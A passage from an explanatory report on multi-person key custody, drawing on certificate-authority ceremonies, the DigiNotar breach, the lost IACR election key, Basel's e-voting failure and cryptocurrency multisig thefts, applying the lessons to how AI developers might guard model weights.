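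The participants were Let's Encrypt staff in trusted roles and auditors from the accounting firm BDO. According to BDO USA's *Report of the Independent Accountant* (2025), the auditors studied the plan beforehand and compared the script with standard practice. During the session they watched every step and tested the controls over the private keys, the backup copies, and the physical keys, tokens and passwords that give access to them. On 30 September they confirmed that Let's Encrypt had followed its script and had created the keys under the control of several people. BDO doesn't give the number of people or the quorum, so outsiders can't work out the odds of collusion as they can for the DNS root.

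The ceremony produced two root keys, valid until 2045, and six intermediate keys. The old roots also signed the new ones (cross-signing) so that devices that trust only the old roots will accept certificates from the new ones. Let's Encrypt expects to hold its next root ceremony in about 2030. A ceremony can take longer than a day. Starfield Technologies' *Root Key Generation Ceremony Report* (2025) describes a two-day ceremony in August 2025 for a subsidiary of the domain registrar GoDaddy.

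Eight months later, the cross-signed certificates turned out to lack a field stating that their keys may be used to authenticate web servers, according to Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026). A policy shared by several browser makers had required this field since June 2025, although the forum's rules only recommend it when an organisation cross-signs its own root. VPN Central's *Let's Encrypt Restores Certificate Issuance After Cross-Signed Root Incident* (2026) reports that Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates at 18:37 UTC on 8 May 2026 and resumed at 21:03. Let's Encrypt then revoked the faulty cross-signatures and made new ones.

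No one had noticed the omission in the published drafts or during the ceremony, and the authority's own checking software had missed it too. BDO's opinion was still correct, because it covered how Let's Encrypt created and protected the keys. A ceremony is good evidence that people followed a script, but it can't make up for a mistake in what they were meant to sign.

The consequences of a root signature can also be hard to see from its certificate. In August 2026 the Japanese authority SECOM (2026) learned from Google's Chrome team that one new cross-signature had unintentionally made Chrome trust existing intermediate keys that another organisation, the domain registry JPRS, operated under the root concerned. Chrome's team had not authorised that. Someone checking only the new certificate could have confirmed every field without noticing the problem, which lay in older certificates further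 down the chain.

### DigiNotar's active keys

DigiNotar also had a two-person rule. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the breach for the Dutch interior ministry, describes how it worked. Two people had to approve a certificate request. An employee at a separate workstation then sent it to one of eight servers, which signed it automatically. The servers and the hardware security module were in a room behind a hand scanner, a PIN code and a set of interlocking doors. Authorised staff had to activate a key with a smartcard and a PIN before the module would use it.

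The weakness was that the module could not check the two approvals, which were recorded in a database. Once staff had activated a key, the module signed whatever the servers submitted. In July 2011 an intruder gained control of all eight servers. DigiNotar's employees were still bound by the two-person rule, but the intruder could now use any active key without a card, a PIN or help from any keyholder.

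Fox-IT found that some of DigiNotar's keys had been active all the time. Certificate authorities publish lists of certificates they have revoked, and each list must be signed with the key that issued the certificates. DigiNotar's servers were producing these lists automatically, which required active keys. The main root key was one of these keys, so a key that belonged offline was ready for use on a network the intruder had reached.

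The investigators identified 531 false certificates, created between 10 and 20 July under six of DigiNotar's issuing authorities:

| Issuing authority | False certificates |
|---|---|
| DigiNotar Public CA 2025 | 184 |
| DigiNotar Cyber CA | 108 |
| DigiNotar Extended Validation CA | 98 |
| Koninklijke Notariele Beroepsorganisatie CA, for the Dutch notaries' association | 67 |
| DigiNotar Public CA - G2 | 56 |
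| Stichting TTP Infos CA | 18 |

Of these, 344 carried the names of websites, including Google, Skype, Facebook and the CIA, and the other 187 carried names imitating the root certificates of other authorities. The true total may be higher. Fox-IT recovered only 333 of the certificates themselves, and it found 236 serial numbers in the servers' databases that matched no known certificate, though some of those may have come from software errors.

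DigiNotar could have limited the damage if it had kept better records of its keys. Signing a false certificate requires an active key, and staff activated keys with cards, so a reliable record that a card had stayed in the safe would have cleared its key. DigiNotar could not produce records of when staff had used the cards. Fox-IT excluded only one key from suspicion, a key used in retail payments whose card had reportedly been in a vault throughout. The module's own log did not help because it held entries for only a short time and lost them whenever someone switched the device off. The manufacturer recommended copying the entries to a separate server, but DigiNotar had not done so. The signing software kept its logs on the servers that the intruder controlled, and on one of them logging had stopped for eight hours during the night of 2 July.

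Fox-IT also did not establish how staff activated the keys in practice, including whether one card could activate several keys or whether the system could restart and activate them with nobody present. An authority should be able to answer such basic questions about custody from its own records. The CA/Browser Forum's current rules require an authority to record when it creates, backs up, stores, recovers or destroys a key. They do not list activation, although a more general duty to log actions on security systems may cover it.

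Because DigiNotar could not show which keys were safe, its genuine certificates could no longer be trusted either. The servers' databases held about 124,000 certificates, including expired and test ones. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September 2011, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Some certificates remained in use after that because so many services depended on them. Those for government services were not revoked until 28 September, and the tax administration kept using some beyond November, with extra precautions.

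### The people it harmed

DigiNotar noticed the false certificates on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine test that compared the certificates issued with the office records. They revoked the ones they could find and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the problem. But they had missed a certificate covering all of Google's sites. Its serial number survived only in a deleted database file.

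From 4 August someone used that certificate on a large scale to pose as Google. A browser can ask an authority whether a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's server replied "good" to 654,313 such queries about the false certificate. It gave that reply for any serial number not recorded as revoked, which was normal practice at the time. The queries came from 298,140 internet addresses, and about 95% of them came from Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues treat the number of addresses as a very rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address and some older browsers never sent queries. The attackers could probably read victims' email, collect their passwords, and use the email access to reset passwords for other services.

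A check outside DigiNotar's control exposed the attack. Chrome had an additional test for Google's own certificates, and on 28 August a user in Iran asked on a Google forum about the warning it displayed. DigiNotar revoked the certificate that triggered the warning the next day, more than three weeks after the large-scale attack began.

### Public logs of certificates

On 1 September, DigiNotar's server began to treat any certificate missing from the office records as revoked, and the forum now generally forbids authorities from answering "good" for a serial number they never assigned. The larger change was Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers designed after the breach. It makes authorities disclose their certificates in public logs, so a website's owner can see every certificate issued for it.

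Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a preliminary version to several logs run by different organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp, a promise to publish the entry within a set period, traditionally 24 hours. The authority puts the timestamps in the final certificate. Chrome, Safari and, since 2025, desktop Firefox reject a publicly trusted certificate that has too few timestamps. Website owners, or services working for them, search the logs for certificates that nobody ordered.

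The logs are built so that their operators can't quietly remove an entry. A log computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each certificate, then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. With four certificates A, B, C and D, it combines the hashes of A and B, then those of C and D, and then the two results. Changing any certificate would change the final hash, which the operator signs and publishes. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. Anyone can then hash C, recompute the final hash, and compare it with the published one. The proof stays short as the log grows, taking about 30 hashes for a billion certificates. A similar proof shows that today's log contains every entry from yesterday's.

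If browsers had required timestamps from public logs in 2011, they would have rejected the false certificate unless DigiNotar's intruder had logged it. Logging it would have made it public around 10 July, giving Google more than three weeks to react before the large-scale attack. Google knows which certificates it ordered, so it can identify a false one without the log's operator having to judge whether the signature is proper. The logs are therefore useful even when an authority's whole quorum is corrupt, as long as somebody outside the authority checks them.

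Logging can't undo the theft of a password or the reading of an email, and an attacker who acts within minutes can do a lot of harm before anyone reads the log entry. Once the owner complains, the authority still has to revoke the certificate, and browsers have to receive that information. This can also fail. Let's Encrypt's *2026.06.03 CRLs Temporarily Missing Revoked Serials* (2026) reported that an internal alert on 3 June 2026 revealed a database fault that had temporarily left recently revoked certificates off the published lists.

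Another drawback of live queries is that they reveal to the authority which sites people visit. Let's Encrypt was answering over four billion of them a day at the start of 2025, and ISRG (2025) objected to them on privacy grounds, although it discarded the data immediately. The forum had already made live queries optional in 2024 and required published lists instead. Fox-IT had used such queries to estimate the number of victims in Iran, so the gain in privacy has removed a way to measure the harm from a future breach.

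Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the damage when revocation fails. DigiNotar's false Google certificate was valid for two years. The maximum lifetime for a new certificate is now 200 days, and it will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

### Approving a delegate instead of each signature

Because a quorum is slow, certificate authorities have people meet to decide which intermediate keys will exist, what those keys may sign and when they expire. Software then makes the individual decisions under fixed rules. *New "Generation Y" Hierarchy of Root and Intermediate Certificates* (Gable, 2025) explains that the intermediate keys from the 2025 ceremony expire long before the roots and can't issue certificates that identify a user to a website. Let's Encrypt also chooses at random which intermediate signs each certificate, to discourage customers from building systems that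 accept only one and so keep each intermediate easy to replace.

Replaceable keys helped Let's Encrypt in May 2026, when it switched back to its older set of keys and resumed issuing certificates within two and a half hours. It did not have to wait for new cross-signatures because it already had an approved alternative, like the DNS keyholders who signed a fallback in advance.

Software can also use a quorum. Before issuing a certificate, an authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by looking for a file on the site. An attacker who diverts traffic near the authority could fake the result, so since March 2025 the forum has required authorities to repeat the check from several places on the internet. They record the outcome as a fraction, such as 3/4 when three of four remote locations agree with the main one. These checks run at machine speed and give some protection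 against a local failure, but not against a software fault common to all the locations.

Delegation moves much of the risk from the keyholders to the software and the people who can change it. Anyone who takes control of the software can issue certificates as quickly as it does. DigiNotar's intruder obtained 85 certificates from one server in under eleven hours, and later took 124 from another in a single burst. At Let's Encrypt's present rate, an hour-long fault in the checking software could affect more than 400,000 certificates, and the people who attended the root ceremony would have no part in the decisions to issue them. Since December 2025, certificate authorities have had to declare that they maintain a mass-revocation plan and test it every year.

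An AI developer could divide decisions about a hosted model in the same way. A quorum could approve the conditions for admitting customers, and software could apply them to each applicant. The software's authority would expire after a set time, and its administrators would be unable to alter its log. This arrangement suits reversible decisions, such as admitting a customer, better than the publication of dangerous outputs.

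Public logging works for certificates because browsers can reject one that isn't logged, but no similar check stops someone from running stolen weights. The servers that run a model every day hold its weights already decrypted, much as DigiNotar's servers had active keys. A developer that relies on a quorum should therefore record each time someone unlocks the weights, on which machines and for how long, and keep that record where an intruder on those machines can't change it.

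## Two elections whose votes could not be decrypted

In two recent elections, the organisers could not use their keys to decrypt votes, whereas DigiNotar failed because an intruder could use its keys. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the Crypto and Eurocrypt conferences, could not decrypt the result of its election because one person had lost a key. In March 2026 the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt could not count 2,048 votes because none of three USB sticks worked.

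### How Helios trustees share a key

The IACR used Helios, an online voting system that keeps each vote secret but lets anyone check the count. Helios divides the power to decrypt among trustees. As Heise's *WTF* explains, each trustee generates a private key and a matching public key. Helios multiplies the public keys to make a single election key, which voters' browsers use to encrypt their votes. No dealer ever knows the whole private key.

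A toy example shows why every trustee has to take part. All the arithmetic is modulo 23. The three trustees choose the private keys 3, 4 and 2, and publish 2³, 2⁴ and 2², which are 8, 16 and 4. Their product, 6, is the election key. To encrypt a vote v, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, a browser picks a random number r and sends two numbers, 2ʳ and 2ᵛ × 6ʳ.

Helios adds up the votes while they are still encrypted, by multiplying all the first numbers and then all the second numbers. Suppose three people vote, two say yes, and the three random numbers add up to 5. The first product is 2⁵, or 9, and the second is 2² × 6⁵, or 8. To remove the 6⁵, each trustee raises the 9 to the power of their private key. The results are 16, 6 and 12, and their product is 2, the same as 6⁵. Dividing 8 by 2 leaves 4, which is 2², so two people voted yes.

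If the third trustee has lost their private key, nobody can supply the 12, and without it any total is possible. With such small numbers, anyone could find the lost private key from the public key, 4, by trial and error. Helios uses numbers hundreds of digits long, for which no known method of finding the private key is practical.

The 3-of-3 rule protects the secrecy of votes rather than the accuracy of the count. Three dishonest trustees could together decrypt individual votes or learn the total before voting closed. They could not announce a false total undetected, because trustees also publish a proof that they calculated their results correctly.

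### One lost key out of three

The IACR had held a month-long vote to fill seven positions. On 21 November 2025 it told its members that one of the three trustees, who made up its election committee, had irretrievably lost a private key. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), a post to a cryptography mailing list, reproduces the announcement. In it the IACR called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and explained that it had required all three trustees for decryption so that no two could collude to learn the outcome or read individual votes.

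The association decided to rerun the election, with another month of voting, and to require only two of the three keys to decrypt the result. According to NDTV, Moti Yung, the trustee who had lost his key, resigned and Michel Abdalla replaced him. A reader commenting on the security writer Bruce Schneier's post *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) pointed out that members had also voted in the original election on changes to the bylaws, including a new position of IT manager.

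Several other readers of that post thought the failure was easy to foresee. Each trustee was a single point of failure, and cryptographers had known since Shamir's 1979 paper how to avoid that. Ben Adida, who developed Helios, was more forgiving. One reader quoted his comment to the New York Times that managing secret keys is the hardest part, "even among the world's best cryptographers".

A reader asked whether the new 2-of-3 rule gave up the original aim, and it does, because any two trustees can now collude to read the votes. Another reader proposed 3-of-5, which still stops any two trustees from reading the votes and survives the loss of two keys. At the 5% failure rate used earlier, 3-of-5 has about a 0.12% chance of misuse and the same chance of lockout, compared with 0.73% for each under 2-of-3. The IACR would have needed two more trustees. It might also have needed a vote, because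 its bylaws require members to approve any substantial change to the voting system in advance.

In one respect 2-of-3 is safer than the old rule, because one trustee can't block the count. When all three trustees are necessary, the last one to respond can combine the others' results with their own, learn the outcome privately, and claim to have lost their key if they dislike it. There is no evidence that this happened in the IACR's case, but outsiders would find it hard to tell such a refusal from an honest loss.

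### Three USB sticks in Basel

Basel-Stadt was running an online voting trial for about 10,300 citizens living abroad and 30 residents with disabilities, using a system developed by Swiss Post. The timeline below draws mainly on the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Media releases* and a written question in the cantonal parliament, Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt's *Interpellation Nr. 24 (März 2026) betreffend «USB-Gate»* (2026).

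| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 March | The canton warns the Federal Chancellery that it may be unable to decrypt the electronic votes |
| 6 March, 4 p.m. | The canton warns the public, with about 1,800 electronic votes received |
| 7 March, evening | The canton confirms that it cannot read the votes, which now number 2,048 |
| 8 March | Voting day |
| 11 March | The Federal Chancellery welcomes the canton's decision to commission an external inquiry |
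| 17 March | The cantonal government upholds a complaint from a voter living abroad and finds a violation of the voter's political rights |
| 17 April | The Federal Chancellery clears three other cantons to use online voting in June |

The first public warning came less than two days before voting day. Slashdot's *Swiss E-Voting Pilot Can't Count 2,048 Ballots* reports that the canton encouraged people to deliver a paper vote instead. This was little use to voters on other continents. About 250 more electronic votes arrived after the canton had counted the first 1,800. In his parliamentary question, Luca Urgese asked whether officials had closed the electronic ballot or at least displayed a warning.

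The public prosecutor opened an investigation into possible electoral fraud, as Swissinfo reported, and the canton stopped its trials for the rest of 2026. The other cantons kept using the same Swiss Post system after reviewing their procedures and adding safeguards, and the Federal Chancellery considered a repeat very unlikely. Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (30 November 2026) reports that five cantons offered online voting the day before and that Basel's trials were still on hold.

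The voter whose complaint had succeeded also wanted the government to address whether the canton's State Chancellery had breached its duty of care. The Federal Supreme Court ruled the voter's appeal on this point inadmissible because the government had already granted the original request. Inside IT reports no findings from the external inquiry or the criminal investigation, so any account of the cause is provisional.

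### Copies, shares or separate keys

In Swiss Post's system, a computer at the canton creates a pair of keys before voting opens. It derives the private key from passwords of 24 to 64 characters and then erases them. To count the votes, officials enter the passwords again and the computer derives the same private key. Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery*, by a security researcher who has spent years looking for flaws in the system, bases this account on the published code and specification. Voters need only the public key, so online voting continued normally after the passwords had become unreadable.

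The canton's rules suggest that the three sticks held copies of the same password, rather than each holding a different board member's password, as the researcher guessed. Under Staatskanzlei Basel-Stadt's *Hardware und Infrastruktur* (2025), each vote has two passwords, one for the administration board and one for the electoral board. Officials store them on separate PIN-protected sticks, with backups, and give the sticks to different people so that the passwords come together only for decryption. A government spokesperson said that staff used three sticks with the correct code and none worked, which also suggests that they were trying one spare after another.

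The sticks therefore most likely held copies of passwords, not shares in a threshold scheme. It isn't certain which stick held which password, but at least one password must have had no readable copy left. If both passwords were needed, as the rules imply, Basel needed every part of its key, as the IACR did, and relied on the backups to avoid a lockout.

The canton did divide one secret, the eight-digit PIN for the safe that holds its voting computers. One group of staff knows four digits and another knows the rest. Half a PIN protects the secret less well than a true share would, because someone who knows it has only 10,000 combinations left to try instead of 100 million.

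Reversemode argues that three secure sticks would not fail together by chance, and suggests that someone may have entered the wrong PIN repeatedly, because many such devices then destroy their data. If the sticks did erase themselves, a feature meant to protect the passwords from thieves caused the lockout. That is possible, but the number of sticks doesn't prove it, because a fault in the model or one mistake in preparing the sticks could also have disabled all three. The canton's rules name a single model of Kingston stick for all its PIN-protected storage, and officials keep the equipment in the same city hall.

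### Precautions and their cost in secrecy

The simplest precaution is a test decryption. Before voting opens, organisers encrypt a made-up ballot and ask the keyholders to decrypt it with the keys they will use for the count. If a key is missing, the organisers can create new ones, since nobody has voted yet. They need to repeat the test later, because a keyholder can pass the first test and then lose the key. It is unclear when Yung lost the key, so a test before voting might not have caught the loss. If the key was already missing halfway through the month, a second test then would have limited the wasted time.

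Basel's preparatory step on 5 March worked as a test, but it came only two days before the canton was due to start decrypting. If the sticks had already failed two weeks earlier, a check then would have left time to close the electronic ballot and collect more votes on paper.

A Helios trustee can take such a test by raising a test number to the power of the private key, which doesn't reveal the key. The organisers should choose the test ballot in public, because a trustee who decrypts whatever arrives could be tricked into decrypting a real vote. A full test in Basel would be riskier because it would put the complete private key on one computer while people were still voting. The canton could reduce that risk by reading one stick at a time on an offline computer and comparing a fingerprint of the password with one recorded when the vote was set up.

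Backups protect against loss but give thieves more copies to steal. Suppose each IACR trustee had kept one backup, and every copy had a 5% chance of loss and a 5% chance of theft, independently of the others. The chance that at least one trustee lost both copies would be 0.75%, down from 14.3% without backups. The chance that thieves obtained all three keys would rise from 0.0125% to 0.09%, well below the 0.73% chance of misuse under a 2-of-3 rule without backups. On these assumptions, the IACR could have kept its 3-of-3 rule and prevented most lockouts with three backups. But a backup doesn't help if a trustee refuses to act, or if a trustee dies and nobody else can find the backup.

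This calculation depends on the copies failing independently, but Basel's apparently did not. The canton could have stored one backup on a different make of stick and another on paper in a sealed envelope. A printed password survives a software fault and any number of wrong PINs. But anyone who opens the envelope can read it, so the canton would have to guard it at least as carefully as the sticks. An organisation can avoid this weakness by splitting access to the backup into shares, as IANA does for the DNS root key.

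If a threshold scheme needs fewer than all of its shares, the remaining keyholders can also replace a lost one. In the 2-of-3 example from the first section, the secret was 7 and the shares were 10, 2 and 5, modulo 11. Suppose the third holder loses the 5. Because the shares lie on a straight line, the third equals twice the second minus the first. The second holder's part is 2 × 2, or 4, and the first holder's part is −10, which is 1 modulo 11. Sending these numbers directly would reveal both shares to the third holder, so the first two holders agree on a random number, say 3. The second holder adds it to 4 and sends 7. The first subtracts it from 1 and sends −2, which is 9 modulo 11. The third holder adds 7 and 9 to get 16, which is the lost 5 modulo 11, and learns nothing else.

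The IACR could not have replaced its lost share under its original rule, which required all three shares, because the remaining two are not enough to work out the third. Under a 2-of-3 rule, replacement works only if a trustee reports the first loss before a second one happens. It barely weakens secrecy, since any two holders could already decrypt everything. The main danger is that someone pretends to be a trustee who has lost a share, so the other trustees have to check who is asking. If a thief may have the old share, they should also renew all the shares.

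### Encrypted votes and encrypted weights

Encrypted weights could become impossible to decrypt in the same way as these votes. Encrypting a file takes only a public key, so a developer could keep encrypting new versions of a model for months after losing the ability to decrypt them. Losing a signing key is less destructive, because anyone who still trusts the old public key can check earlier signatures.

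A developer can test for this without decrypting the weights. It can encrypt a small, harmless file to the same group of keyholders and ask them every few months to decrypt it. That shows the shares still work, provided the keyholders use threshold decryption rather than rebuild the key. The developer should also compare a fingerprint of the encrypted weights with an earlier one, because a working key is no help if the stored file is damaged.

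The consequences of a lockout depend on whether the organisation can replace what it locked. The IACR asked its members to vote a second time. Basel could not do this before the count, and 2,048 people's votes went uncounted. An AI developer could retrain the model at great expense, but the new weights would not be identical to the old ones.

The developer will usually have another copy of the weights, for example on the servers that run the model, at a cloud company, or among the versions saved during training. A readable copy of the votes would have rescued either election, but it would also have destroyed the secrecy that the trustees or boards were there to protect. Spare copies of weights create a similar problem, because an administrator who can open one alone can leak the model without the quorum that guards the main copy.

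A safer arrangement is to encrypt the spare to a second group of keyholders who use different devices and work elsewhere. This reduces the risk of lockout, though it gives an attacker two groups to choose from. The quorum protects a model best when no server is running it, such as when the developer has withdrawn it or decided not to release it. But if the encrypted copies are the only ones left, losing the key would make the model unrecoverable.

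## Cryptocurrency thefts from wallets that needed several signatures

People who own cryptocurrency control it with a private key, which they use to sign transfers. The computers that maintain the blockchain, a public ledger of who owns what, accept any transfer with a valid signature. No bank stands in between to question a payment, so anyone who can sign can take the money. Companies that hold large sums therefore often protect them with a quorum, either by requiring several signatures or by dividing one key into shares. Most of the failures here are misuse, rather than the lockout seen in the two elections, because skilled thieves have spent years looking for ways around these quorums.

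The table compares five cases. Of the 2026 cases, Drift is the most informative about quorums. The Binance theft was far larger, but the thieves attacked the software that signs transfers rather than a group of keyholders.

| Service | Nominal protection | What was enough in practice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | Five of nine validators | Control of one company's systems | Almost $600 million |
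| Multichain, July 2023 | A key divided among several servers | One executive's cloud account | Over $130 million |
| Bybit, February 2025 | At least three signers | One altered web page that the signers relied on | About $1.5 billion |
| Drift, April 2026 | Two of five council members | Two members who misunderstood a request | About $280 million |
| Binance, October 2026 | The company's usual withdrawal process | Access to the signing service | About $6.3 billion |

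### Keyholders who were not independent

Ronin is the blockchain behind the online game Axie Infinity. According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, each withdrawal needed signatures from five of the nine computers called validators. Sky Mavis, the company that makes the game, ran four of the nine. A fifth belonged to Axie DAO, an online organisation connected with the game. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO for help with heavy traffic in November 2021, and Axie DAO let the company sign on its behalf. They ended the arrangement in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. An intruder who got into Sky Mavis's systems the following March could therefore obtain all five signatures.

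The intruder took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token tied to the dollar, according to The Block's *Ronin replaces compromised validators and plans to ‘bolster’ security*.

If each keyholder has a 5% chance of failing, as in the earlier sections, the chance that at least five of nine independent validators fail is 0.003%, or about one in 30,000. But on Ronin, Sky Mavis held four of the nine keys, so an attacker needed only Sky Mavis and any one of the other five validators. The chance of that is 0.05 × (1 − 0.95⁵), or 1.1%. With the leftover permission, Sky Mavis alone was enough, and the chance was 5%, the same as for a single keyholder. On these assumptions, giving four keys to one company multiplied the risk by about 340, and the leftover permission multiplied it again by a little over four.

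Multichain, a service for moving assets between blockchains, had even less independence. It used threshold signing, with shares of its key on servers that several operators were supposed to run. Chinese police detained its chief executive, Zhaojun, on 21 May 2023. The rest of the team then found that the operators could no longer get into the servers, according to its statement in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023). The number of shares made no difference because all the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else could log in to.

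Multichain suffered both kinds of failure a quorum is meant to prevent. Users' transfers were stuck within days of the arrest, and the team could not repair the service, yet large sums were withdrawn from it in July. Blockworks' *Multichain* reports that the team attributed withdrawals of over $130 million to Zhaojun and his sister, while The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China* puts the amount in the sister's hands at $220 million. The account of who controlled the servers comes from the remaining team, which had an interest in blaming someone else, so it is weaker evidence than a forensic report or a court finding.

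A list of keyholders' names would not have revealed the problem at either company. An auditor has to trace each key to the machine that stores it, the account that runs the machine, and the people who can reset that account's password. If several keys trace back to the same person or company, the real quorum is smaller than the official one.

Adding more holders does not solve this. Chainflip, a cryptocurrency exchange service, divides its signing key among 150 validators, requires 100 of them to sign, and replaces the key every three days. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* reports that someone still used the key to take $12 million in November 2026. Chainflip told the thief that it had identified how the key was exposed, but it had not published its findings. If each validator had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of 100 failures would be below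 one in 10⁹⁰, so a fault in something that all the validators shared seems much more likely than 100 separate break-ins.

### Permissions that stayed in force too long

Sky Mavis needed the permission Axie DAO gave it for only about a month, to handle a temporary surge of traffic, but the permission remained a danger for another three months. Axie DAO could have set an end date when it granted the permission, so that nobody had to remember to cancel it. Temporary access is easy to overlook because everything keeps working after people stop using it.

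Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, had a five-member Security Council, and any two members could change how the service worked. A Solana request normally expires about 90 seconds after someone prepares it, according to the security company Blockaid. The network also offers a format that does not expire, for signers who need more time. Before 1 April 2026, an attacker persuaded two council members to approve requests in this format, then kept the approvals until they were useful.

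Four Pillars, a research firm, found that the attacker began setting up the necessary accounts about nine days before the theft. Drift changed the council's membership during that period, around 27 March, but this did not stop the attack. The attacker used the two approvals to take over the council's powers and then stole about $280 million. Drift gave that figure in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026).

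The DNS keyholders also sign in advance, but their signatures cover stated dates and soon expire. An AI developer that lets its keyholders approve a launch in advance needs similar limits. The approval should identify the exact model version by its fingerprint, expire on a stated date, and become invalid if the group of keyholders changes. Each keyholder also needs a way to withdraw consent after signing, for instance if a late safety test goes badly.

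### Approvers who could not see what they approved

On 21 February 2025, staff at Bybit, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, set out to move some ether from a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline, to a wallet for everyday use. At least three people had to approve the transfer through Safe{Wallet}, a widely used product from another company. NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* explains that the signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the request they signed gave the attackers control of the whole cold wallet. TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack* puts the loss at about $1.5 billion, while other accounts put it at $1.4 billion.

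Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. CertiK's *Bybit incident technical analysis* summarises a livestream soon after the theft in which Zhou said that the page had displayed the correct destination and that the signers had confirmed its web address. The address was genuine, but the page was not showing the real request. Sygnia, which investigated the theft, traced the cause to malicious code from Safe's own infrastructure and found no sign of a break-in at Bybit, according to DL News. The security firm Verichains investigated separately and reached the same conclusion.

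Bybit's signers held different keys but all got their information from one supplier, so additional signers would have seen the same false page.

Bybit's signers could also have checked the transaction on their hardware devices, each of which stores a key and has its own small screen. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit crypto theft* said that the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on the device. How much a check would have helped depends on whether the device displayed those details in a form people could understand. A signer can compare a familiar address, but few people can read a long string of program code and recognise that it transfers ownership of a wallet.

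Drift's council members also misunderstood what they were approving. BlockSec, a blockchain security firm, says the attacker used phishing or misleading requests, and notes that Drift had not yet published a full investigation. It isn't clear what the two members saw on their screens, or whether a better display would have prevented the mistake, because a person who trusts the sender of a request may approve it without reading closely.

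The DNS ceremony avoids relying on one screen, because Verisign's representative reads out the fingerprint from a separate copy. Keyholders approving the release of a model could do the same by calculating the file's fingerprint on their own computers and comparing it with one from the team that ran the safety tests. This would show that they were approving the model the team had tested, though not that the tests were adequate.

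### Software that signs without keyholders

Binance, another large exchange, lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026, more than twice as much as the other four services combined. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours, reported no evidence that anyone had stolen a private key. The attackers had reached the service that signs transfers and submitted their own transfers to it. DigiNotar's signing servers had the same weakness.

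EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) summarises Binance's later report. On 20 October the attackers used a compromised computer and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of two engineers who worked on its wallets. One device held a credential for installing programs on the company's servers. The resulting transfers bypassed the usual withdrawal process. In four minutes, too little time for a committee to intervene, 233 million units of the currency XRP left five hot wallets, whose keys are online so that customers can withdraw money quickly.

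The campaign had begun with a different engineer in June. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Binance noticed the problem, replaced the engineer's computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues. Keyholders who work together are exposed in the same way, because an attacker who gets into one person's messages can find out who the others are and how to approach them. After a break-in, an organisation should also check the other keyholders' devices. Binance has promised a review by outside experts but has given no date, so this account of the cause still comes from Binance itself.

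### How often keyholders collude

None of the five cases includes a documented agreement among keyholders to steal. Multichain comes closest, but if its team is right about the cloud account, Zhaojun did not need an accomplice among the keyholders. Outsiders carried out the other four thefts. The FBI attributed the Bybit and Binance thefts to North Korean groups, although North Korea denies responsibility for the Binance theft. Analysts suspect that North Korea was also behind the attack on Drift.

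TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) covers the year up to April, before the Binance theft, and attributes that share to two attacks, one of them on Drift. For 2025, TRM attributed more than half of about $2.7 billion in thefts to North Korea. It also found that the largest losses from 2023 to 2025 increasingly came from stolen keys, compromised signers and attacks on suppliers rather than from flaws in blockchain programs, according to Crowdfund Insider's *N Korea ‘Behind’ Over Half of 2025’s $2.7bn Crypto Theft*.

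These figures show that compromise accounts for most of the stolen money, but they don't give a rate for collusion. TRM categorizes thefts by how the thieves got in and doesn't separately count keyholders who conspired. The totals also measure value, so a few enormous thefts by outsiders can outweigh many smaller ones by insiders. The five famous cases are too few to settle the matter, because even if they were a random sample, finding no collusion among them would be compatible with a true rate as high as 45%.

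Some collusion may also be mistaken for hacking. If three keyholders sign a theft together and then report that someone stole their keys, the blockchain shows the same signatures as it would after a real hack. But documented collusion may be rare partly because quorums deter it. A dishonest keyholder has to approach others, and any of them might report the attempt.

North Korea has also placed its own citizens in technical jobs at cryptocurrency companies, where they gained access to privileged information, according to Fortune's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025). One such employee in a quorum would be a single dishonest holder, but two would already be conspiring before either received a key, even though they would look like unrelated hires to the employer. An AI developer whose model interests a foreign government should consider this possibility when choosing keyholders.

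Someone can also buy a quorum when its votes are for sale. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* describes an attack on Neutron, a blockchain that was being wound down. The attacker spent $20,200 on voting tokens and won control of applications containing $9.5 million. The quorum had become much cheaper than the assets it protected, and the attacker didn't need any existing holder to agree to anything dishonest.

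The cryptocurrency thefts suggest that designers should estimate the chance of compromise separately from the chance of dishonesty, and expect compromise to be more likely, at least when the attacker is a well-funded state. The thefts also suggest spending more on securing keyholders' devices and suppliers than on background checks, without dropping the checks.

### Remedies and the delays they add

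After the Ronin theft, the network raised its quorum from five of nine validators to eight of nine, Fortune (2022) reported, and replaced the validators that Sky Mavis had run. It planned to have 21 validators within three months, according to ForkLog, and eventually 100, according to The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022).

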